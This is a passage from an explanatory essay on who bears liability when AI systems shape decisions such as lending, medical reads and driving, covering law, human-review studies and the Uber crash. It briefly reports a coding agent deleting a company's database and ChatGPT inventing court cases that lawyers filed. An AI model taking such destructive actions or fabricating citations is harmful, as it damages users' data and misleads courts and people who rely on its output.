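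The law also partly settles the question that *Mobley v. Workday* left open about general-purpose chatbots. It excludes a chatbot that nobody has marketed, configured or intended for decisions of this kind, provided its usage policy prohibits that use. The developer of such a chatbot therefore has a good argument against being held responsible when a manager pastes in 200 CVs and asks which to reject. The employer would still have to answer for discriminatory rejections under existing law.

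Companies can't freely undo this division by contract, because a term is void if it makes one company cover the other's liability for the other's part in the discrimination. So the lender couldn't agree to pay the developer's $600 in return for a cheaper model. A contract can protect the developer in this way only if the developer has met its duties to document the system and the deployer uses the system for something the developer never intended. Both companies may still buy insurance.

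Finally, using an automated system is not a defence to breaking the law. Like California's ban on blaming the AI, this rule doesn't give anyone a new claim. An applicant still has to prove discrimination under the existing statutes, which most of the lender's 60 wrongly rejected applicants probably couldn't do. The law lets them ask for human review, but a fresh decision doesn't repay the extra interest on a loan they have already taken elsewhere.

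### Shared causes and the claimant's fault in English law

An English court has to decide which parties caused a loss before dividing it. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" a party's carelessness. That test works when every contribution was necessary, as was probably true when the AI agent emailed a customer's private information to the wrong person. It can fail when there were more contributions than were needed to cause the harm.

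When several parties at fault contribute to a loss, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement applies a principle called material contribution to damage. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, describe its example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other run with an AI system. Each carelessly releases the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution past a threshold. If there were a third plant, and the waste from any two were enough to kill the fish, each plant could truthfully argue that the fish would have died without its own waste. The "but for" test would then absurdly leave nobody liable.

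Under the material contribution principle, it may be enough to show that each party's fault probably contributed significantly to the harm. English courts have mostly used the principle in industrial disease and medical negligence cases, but Mishcon de Reya notes that the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it more generally. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why it couldn't apply to AI. For example, it might help a patient if three suppliers had carelessly provided faulty training data and any two of the batches would have made a diagnostic tool miss her tumour. She would still need to prove that each supplier owed her a duty and was careless, and that its data played a part.

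English law generally makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, so the patient wouldn't have to sue all three suppliers. A supplier that pays can claim a contribution from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect a hospital trust that is liable for a defective diagnostic tool to seek a contribution from the tool's developer, unless their contract prevents it.

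The claimant's own carelessness can reduce the award. Until 1945 it defeated the claim altogether. The legal scholar Steele explains that Parliament replaced that rule with one that lets the court reduce the award by whatever amount it thinks "just and equitable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that contributory negligence can reduce liability for AI harm but never extinguish it. Other countries with similar legal traditions have gone further. In New South Wales, the *Civil Liability Act 2002* allows a court to reduce damages by 100%.

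The taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI system's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. It also includes users who ignore the system's warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear. The taskforce thinks this defence is more likely to succeed against commercial users, and Mills & Reeve adds that courts are less likely to find private individuals negligent.

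All of these people were using the AI system themselves. The defence is much weaker against people assessed by somebody else's system. A rejected loan applicant never sees the model's output and can't step in when it makes mistakes. Unless she gave the lender wrong information, it is hard to see how she could have been more careful.

### Turning gaps into overlaps

A more ambitious proposal would change who has to prove what. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, use "liability gap" for any case in which legal liability doesn't match moral responsibility. The term covers cases where no one is liable, where the wrong person is liable, and where several parties escape liability by blaming each other or by choosing the legal system that suits them best.

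Their example is a drone that learns from experience. It swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft, crashes and injures someone on the ground. The operator couldn't influence the manoeuvre, and the manufacturer can argue that the drone did what it should have. Yet both chose to put drones in the air and gained from it, and each could have thought about where a swerving drone might land.

Custers and colleagues would presume that everyone involved in making, deploying and using an AI system is liable unless they can prove that they had no control over what happened. Each would pay in proportion to its control or influence. A party with little power would have limited duties. For example, an engineer who notices a danger but can't fix it would only have to report it.

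Reversing the burden of proof would greatly help the person on the ground, because the companies know how the drone works and she doesn't. But Custers and colleagues deliberately prefer proportionate shares to joint and several liability. This makes it harder for victims to recover their losses, because there are more defendants and each is liable for less. If ten companies had contributed equally to the lender's model, the rejected applicant would have to collect $200 from each, and she would not recover the share of any company that had closed.

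They recognise that suing ten parties costs more than suing one, and want court procedure to change so that the extra cost doesn't deter claims. They also accept that their approach could discourage innovation and that courts would have to work out the shares case by case. Combining their presumption with joint and several liability would be simpler for the claimant. She could then collect the full $2,000 from one company, which would have to recover the other nine shares itself. That would be hard on a small supplier if it were the only one with money, but the companies at least know who the others are.

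## Giving the reviewer authority, information and time

When asked who is accountable for an AI system's decisions, many companies name an employee who checks its output. The lender could do the same, since its reviewers can overturn any recommended rejection. Both the protection this gives the applicant and the blame a reviewer deserves for missing an error depend on what she can see, what she is allowed to do and how much time she has.

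### Conditions that an outsider can check

Artificial Impact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* lists four things a reviewer needs: competence, time, information and authority. A reviewer also needs a way to stop the system, because overturning decisions one at a time does little about a fault that affects hundreds of them. An organisation can easily promise all five in a policy document, so it helps to ask what evidence an auditor or a court would look for.

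A reviewer has authority if she can overturn a rejection on her own and without penalty. An auditor could ask whether an override needs a manager's signature when a confirmation doesn't, and whether the lender sets bonuses by the number of cases closed. Even without pressure from managers, the reviewer has a reason to confirm the model's rejections. If she overturns one and the borrower defaults, the lender can trace the bad loan to her. If she confirms a wrong rejection, the applicant goes elsewhere and the lender probably never finds out. The lender can reduce this imbalance by also looking for wrong rejections, for example by rechecking a sample of the applicants it turned away.

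A loan reviewer needs the applicant's payslips and bank statements as well as the model's score. If she sees only the score and a summary that the model wrote, she has no independent evidence to check the score against. She also needs to know where the model tends to go wrong, which the developer may know better than the lender. The law that the Colorado General Assembly passed in 2026 requires developers to give deployers a system's known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review.

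A certificate of attendance is weak evidence of training. The lender would learn more by giving reviewers old applications with known answers and seeing how many they get right.

Time is the easiest condition to check, since it takes only the number of cases and the hours available.

Reviewers need the power to stop the system when its errors have a common cause. If the model started rejecting everyone whose employer had recently changed its name, the reviewers would probably notice before their managers did. They would need a way to hold all such rejections until someone had investigated. With AI agents, a person may not be able to intervene in time. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database took about nine seconds. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that an agent can run through several decision points before anyone sees the result, so its designers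 have to decide in advance where it pauses for a person's judgement.

### What six minutes a case can buy

The lender's four reviewers each have 30 hours a week, or 7,200 minutes in total, to review 1,200 recommended rejections. That is 6 minutes a case. A proper check means reading the documents and working out whether the applicant meets the lender's standard. If it takes 15 minutes and catches half of the errors (both figures are invented), the reviewers can properly check 480 cases. If they choose those cases at random, they will come across about 24 of the 60 errors and catch 12, leaving 48 uncorrected.

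Ten reviewers could check every case, but 30 wrong rejections a week would still stand because a proper check catches only half of them. Hiring six more reviewers would therefore prevent another 18 wrong rejections a week.

A cheaper improvement is to choose the 480 cases better. Many of the model's errors may be in applications close to its cut-off, or in unusual ones, such as those from people with several part-time jobs. If the lender could pick 480 cases that contained 40 of the errors, the same four reviewers would catch 20. Catching that many with random selection would take almost seven reviewers.

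| Staffing and choice of cases | Proper checks | Errors caught | Errors that stand | Weekly cost to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 reviewers, random cases | 480 | 12 | 48 | $96,000 |
| 4 reviewers, well-chosen cases | 480 | 20 | 40 | $80,000 |
| 10 reviewers, every case | 1,200 | 30 | 30 | $60,000 |

The lender could also have its four reviewers spend six minutes on every decision. Proper checks of 480 randomly chosen decisions would catch 12 of the 60 errors, so the six-minute reviews would do better only if they caught more than a fifth of the errors. The lender doesn't know whether they would, but it may be tempted to choose them anyway because it could then tell every applicant that a person reviewed the decision. With 480 proper checks, it couldn't truthfully tell the other 720 applicants that.

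These numbers also depend on volume. Stanford Law School suggests asking which parts of an organisation's oversight would grow if its use of an AI system grew a hundredfold. The lender's oversight would fail with much less growth. If the model's recommendations doubled and the staff stayed the same, reviewers would have three minutes per case, though the lender's written policy on human review would still be accurate.

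### Do reviewers catch errors?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". He also thought the policies did harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He wanted agencies to show, before they adopted an algorithm, that the kind of oversight they planned worked. His evidence came mostly from older tools, such as the risk scores that judges use, so newer experiments are a better guide to current systems.

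One of these comes close to the lender's situation. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the advice.

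This is discouraging for anyone who relies on reviewers to prevent bias. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so a reviewer who sees only a few applications at a time may be unable to notice it. A wrong rejection at the invented lender is easier to find because the evidence is in that applicant's file. The lender should probably look for bias by analysing its decisions in bulk and use its reviewers to catch individual mistakes.

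Training does not remove automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

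If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by roughly 28 points. The doctors would still have scored above 50%, so they were not copying every answer. But the study was small, and half of the recommendations in one group were wrong, compared with one in twenty at the lender. A reviewer who has just confirmed thirty correct rejections in a row may be less alert than a doctor who keeps seeing strange advice.

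In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, alone and with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect on frequency. It also tested only one kind of visual judgement, whereas a loan reviewer in a hurry may leave documents unopened.

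The design of the review task can also affect how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people evaluated AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. Many companies ask reviewers to justify an override in writing but let them confirm the output with one click. The written justification creates a record, but the experiment suggests that requiring it only for overrides may also discourage them. The lender could ask for a short reason for both overrides and confirmations, or for neither.

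The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening. The AI system gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and that the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower. False alarms did not rise significantly. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group.

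The trial supports choosing which cases get the most human attention, as the lender would do by picking its 480 cases well. But it does not show how often radiologists caught the AI system's mistakes, and much of the gain may have come from the system catching theirs. The radiologists were also specialists who saw the scan itself and made the final decision, so their role was very different from that of a clerk approving a score.

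None of these studies gives a catch rate that the lender could use. The 50% rate is an assumption, and the lender would have to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors to replace it.

### Colorado's "meaningful human review"

Under Colorado's new AI law, a person who suffers an adverse decision that an automated system materially influenced can ask for "meaningful human review". The deployer must designate a reviewer who has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and who:

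- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
- has training for the task
- "does not default to the system output"
- has enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

This covers most of the conditions for real review, but not time. A reviewer with six minutes may formally meet every requirement, but if the primary evidence takes fifteen minutes to read, it would be hard to show that she had considered it.

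The right also has two large limits. The deployer has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only to people who ask for one after the decision. The invented lender's reviewers work before the decision, so their checks don't automatically satisfy the law. After they overturned 12 rejections each week, the lender would still send out 1,188. If one in ten of those applicants asked for a review, and each review took 15 minutes, the requests would fill one reviewer's whole week of about 30 hours.

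The state's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) filed a draft in August that was much more specific than the statute. It required the reviewer, whenever feasible, to be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, the company had to protect them from retaliation, and no automated decision system could help with the review. The draft also listed factors for deciding what is commercially reasonable, including the size of the harm, whether it can be reversed, the size of the company and the cost of one more review. The company would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumed that review was reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing.

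One of the draft's examples would weaken all this for borrowers. In it, an automated system refuses a shopper who applies for a store's credit card at the checkout. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that her credit score was below the card's threshold. The draft treated this as a sufficient review, even though nobody had looked at the underlying evidence.

That is reasonable if the store's policy is to refuse everyone below a certain score. It doesn't suit a model that estimates whether someone meets a standard, because such a model can work as designed and still be wrong 5% of the time. A reviewer who checked only whether the lender's model had malfunctioned would confirm all 60 wrong rejections. Elsewhere, the draft suggested considering new evidence when the system had lacked important information, so an applicant who sent a missing payslip would do better than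 one who only insisted that the model was wrong.

The department revised the draft in October, and both sides objected. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the review rule was still too prescriptive, because the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override. This reading omits the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output, which are the parts of the definition that an employer could most easily neglect. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

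Crenshaw has a better point about a different rule. The October draft presumes that a system materially influenced a decision about a person if the decision-maker reviewed an output about that person and the outcome was consistent with it. He objects that the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion on independent grounds. He is right, but the company can rebut it, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Agreement alone doesn't show whether the reviewer thought independently, so it seems fair to ask the company for that evidence. If the reviewer wrote down her own view before opening the model's recommendation, that record would be some evidence.

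It is unclear how strictly Colorado will apply the law at first. Crenshaw reports that the department intends to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier version of the law.

California instead uses human review to decide which systems its rules cover. Its regulations on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only when a business makes a significant decision without "human involvement". Zweifel-Keegan explains that involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision on that basis. A lender that meets this test is outside the rules altogether, so lenders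 have a strong incentive to overstate what their reviewers do. Overstating it would help a lender less in Colorado, because the law there can still cover a system that only assists a decision.

### The European rules on oversight and scores

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between developer and deployer. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires the developer to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

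The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use, so a lender like the invented one would fall under both articles in the EU. But lawmakers have postponed the obligations for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, until 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the 16-month delay did not change what the oversight duties require.

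The split makes sense because only the developer can build a usable override into the software, and only the deployer can decide how many cases a reviewer gets. But neither article sets a minimum time per case. A developer could supply clear explanations and a large stop button, and the lender could still give its reviewers only six minutes per case. An applicant's lawyer would then have to argue that a duty to support reviewers includes giving them enough time. That is a natural reading, but the articles leave time open to interpretation even though it is the easiest condition to measure.

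Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When such decisions are permitted under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. A company might try to avoid the article by having an employee sign off on each decision.

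The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and gave her only general information. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Had the court ruled differently, neither company might have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

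Artificial Impact describes the ruling as treating a score that a human rubber-stamps as an automated decision. That is roughly right, but the court attributed the decision to the bureau that produced the score, not to the employee who followed it. A developer that scores applicants for a lender may therefore owe those applicants duties under the GDPR even though it never deals with them. If the lender runs the model itself, the same reasoning suggests that a reviewer's signature alone won't take its decisions outside Article 22.

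It is less clear how closely a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor SCHUFA score almost always led to refusal. The invented lender's model recommends 1,200 rejections, and its reviewers uphold 1,188 of them, or 99%. But 1,140 of the recommendations, or 95%, are correct, so even perfect reviewers would uphold that many. A court would need to know how the reviewers reach their decisions as well as how often they agree with the model.

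### Fair warning in the Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with time more directly, at least for drivers. It allows the government to authorise cars that drive themselves for part of a journey, with someone in the driving seat whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. That person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for other things, such as insurance.

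When the car needs a human to take over, it has to issue a "transition demand", which starts a period of time for the handover:

1. The car has to communicate the demand in a way that the person can perceive.
2. The period has to be long enough for them to prepare and take control.
3. The car has to keep driving safely and legally until the period ends, and the person generally keeps their immunity until then.
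4. Once the period ends, they are responsible for the driving again. If they haven't taken control, the car still has to deal with the situation safely.

A user-in-charge becomes answerable only after a clear warning and a fair chance to respond. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test crash, by contrast, was expected to watch the road while the software drove.

By the same principle, a reviewer at the lender who has 6 minutes for a 15-minute check would not be answerable for most of the errors left uncorrected. The comparison is inexact because a reviewer has a queue, while a driver has to respond to one demand at a time. This strengthens the case for a time limit, since a queue can use up a reviewer's attention even if no single case looks too difficult.

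The Act also requires the car to remain safe if the driver fails to respond. The equivalent at the lender would be that when a reviewer does nothing, the rejection doesn't go out automatically at the end of the week. It could wait, or the applicant could receive a smaller loan in the meantime. Both options cost the lender money, which gives it a reason to hire enough reviewers.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

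The health insurer Cigna became the standard example of review without enough time. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used a system called PXDX to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to Stanford Law School, doctors denied the claims in batches, and patients then received a vaguely worded letter and had to appeal to get a closer review.

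Cigna disputed the report's account. It said PXDX was a simple tool, not AI, that matched billing codes for common, low-cost procedures against Cigna's published coverage rules. It also said that the check took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it, and that it helped pay doctors faster.

If that description is accurate, a short review may have been enough to confirm that two codes didn't match, and a doctor's judgement would have added little. The average review time also doesn't show how many denials were wrong. But it is unclear from the reply what the doctors contributed in 1.2 seconds. A company that needs a doctor's decision can't get one from a mechanical match. If no doctor's decision is needed, the company shouldn't present the denial as if a doctor had considered it. The patient may also still owe money for treatment already received.

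### Signs that a review is empty

A short average review time is one of several warning signs an outsider can find in a company's data. Each also has a more innocent explanation, so it is useful to look for evidence that would show which explanation is right.

| Sign | What else could explain it | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost never override the model | The model is rarely wrong | An independent recheck of a random sample of confirmed decisions |
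| Decisions take seconds | Most of the cases are obvious | Whether reviewers slow down for difficult cases |
| Reviewers rarely open the documents | The review screen already shows the relevant evidence | Whether they open documents when the screen leaves something out |
| Time per case falls as volume rises | Practice or better software has made reviewers faster | Whether they still catch the same share of known errors |
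| Written reasons are nearly identical | Lawyers require standard wording | Whether a reviewer can explain a particular case from the file |
| Overrides drop after a manager comments on them | The earlier overrides were mistakes | Whether the overturned applicants went on to repay their loans |

An override rate means little without an estimate of how often the model is wrong. Artificial Impact suggests that a reviewer who overrules the model 0.1% of the time isn't overseeing anything. At the invented lender, this would mean about one override a week when there are 60 errors to find, so the suspicion would be justified. But if the model made only two errors in its 1,200 weekly recommendations, one override a week would catch half of them.

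The lender's reviewers properly check a random 480 of 1,200 recommendations and overturn 12, or 1% of the total. If they checked every case as carefully, the rate would be 2.5%. The rate is lower because 720 cases get no proper check, but someone who saw only the 1% might conclude that the reviewers were careless. A high override rate isn't necessarily reassuring either, because reviewers can overturn correct recommendations, which for a lender means giving loans to people who don't meet its standard.

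A more direct test is to plant known errors. The lender could take old applications that the model wrongly rejected, change the names and add 20 of them to the reviewers' queue each week. It should tell the reviewers about the planted cases so that they treat them as a check on the process and not as a trap. At 15 minutes each, the planted cases would use 5 of the 120 hours available.

One week's result would not be enough. If the reviewers caught 10 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Catching 100 of 200 over ten weeks would narrow that range to about 43–57%. The lender would then know whether its assumed 50% was right, and if reviewers with 15 minutes caught far more than reviewers with 6, it would have evidence for hiring more reviewers.

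## When the nearest person takes the blame

If one of the lender's wrong rejections reached the newspapers, the reviewer who approved it would be easy to blame because her name is on the decision. She may deserve the blame, or she may have had no real chance of catching the error. Similar disputes have followed accidents with automated systems for decades.

### Control moves but the duty stays

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can absorb the blame in a similar way, despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

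Aviation shows how this comes about:

1. The autopilot takes over most of the flying, and the pilots mainly monitor it.
2. They get less practice at flying by hand, and their attention drifts.
3. Something happens that the autopilot can't handle, so it hands control back to them in the middle of an emergency.
4. US rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, as they did before autopilots did most of the work.

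Certification adds to the problem. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover looks like the pilot's failure.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot had disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane's had not yet been replaced. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

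Elish finds the same pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off emergency cooling pumps. They had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full.

She accepts that the operators made serious mistakes in both cases, but objects that the people who designed the controls and managed the plant attracted too little attention. That seems right, though we can't use the concept to determine how much blame the operators deserved, or infer from two famous accidents how often this happens.

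Elish gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The public learned of this almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to examine the system.

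The nearest person is not always an operator. Google attributed its test cars' accidents almost entirely to other drivers, many of whom had hit the cars from behind. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than those drivers expected. If so, the drivers were in much the same position as the users and victims whom some mock jurors blamed for an AI system's fault.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

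On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

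| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The software reclassifies her several times, as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
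| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber's design explains much of this. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them. The one-second delay was meant to prevent hard braking for false alarms and let the driver take over, but the car didn't alert the driver when the delay began.

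Uber had also removed other protections. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

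A television show was streaming on the phone of Vasquez, the backup driver, throughout the trip, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

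Uber banned its drivers from using phones and had cameras pointing at them, but it rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 drivers breaking the rule in the 11 months to February 2018 and dismissed nine of them. Uber therefore knew about the problem, yet the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not determine legal fault, but readers can easily mistake "probable cause" for a finding of it.

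In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no further reasons (Jones Day, 2019). The law professor Bryant Walker Smith cautioned that the decision did not exonerate the company (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court put her on supervised probation for three years from 28 July 2023 (*Sentencing Order*, 2023).

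Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because she had a clear view and working brakes, and watching the road was her main task. But Uber's response to the crash shows how much more it controlled. It switched Volvo's braking back on, returned a second person to each car and installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away. In Uber's own simulation, software from six months after the crash began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Vasquez could not have made any of these changes, but only she faced criminal punishment.

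### Doctors who disagree with the machine

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues apply a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Usually, an AI system makes a recommendation and a doctor makes the final decision. They argue that this can reduce the doctor to a quick check on the system while leaving her legally responsible for the result, even though she can't see how the system reached its recommendation.

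A doctor employed by an English hospital rarely pays compensation herself, because the hospital is liable for her negligence. She can still face her regulator, lose her reputation and live with having harmed a patient.

An experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 tested how AI affects the blame placed on radiologists. More than 1,300 people judged two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether there was an AI system, what it found and whether participants learned its error rate (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version.

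For the brain bleed, 2 Minute Medicine (2025) gives the first four results below. The last comes from AZmed, a vendor of radiology AI.

| What participants were told | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% |

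In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality, compared with about 64% when the AI had missed it too.

Some extra blame is reasonable, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning had more information than one who received none. But if half of the alarms are false, dismissing them is a normal part of the job. Participants seem to have understood this once somebody told them. A hospital could therefore protect its radiologists by keeping good records of its system's false alarms, provided that a real jury reacts like people reading a short description by themselves.

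The results also give radiologists a reason to follow the AI against their own judgement. If they agree with it and both are wrong, jurors are more forgiving. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI.

In a follow-up published in March 2026, the researchers changed the radiologist's routine. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors, in two groups, read a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury.

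Penn State reports that nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The second reading did not help this patient, but it was evidence that the radiologist had thought independently. Because a second reading takes time, a hospital that required one without reducing the number of scans might improve its legal records but make its readings worse.

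### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers are responsible for the citations they file, although those who file AI-invented ones may at first look like another case of the nearest person taking the blame. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. ChatGPT invented several court decisions, and Schwartz put them into a brief. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without checking them. The airline's lawyers said they couldn't find the cases, but Schwartz and LoDuca kept defending them even after the judge asked for copies. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He didn't object to lawyers using AI, but he held them responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

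Later penalties have sometimes been harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar authorities. She did not sanction their firm because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the problem.

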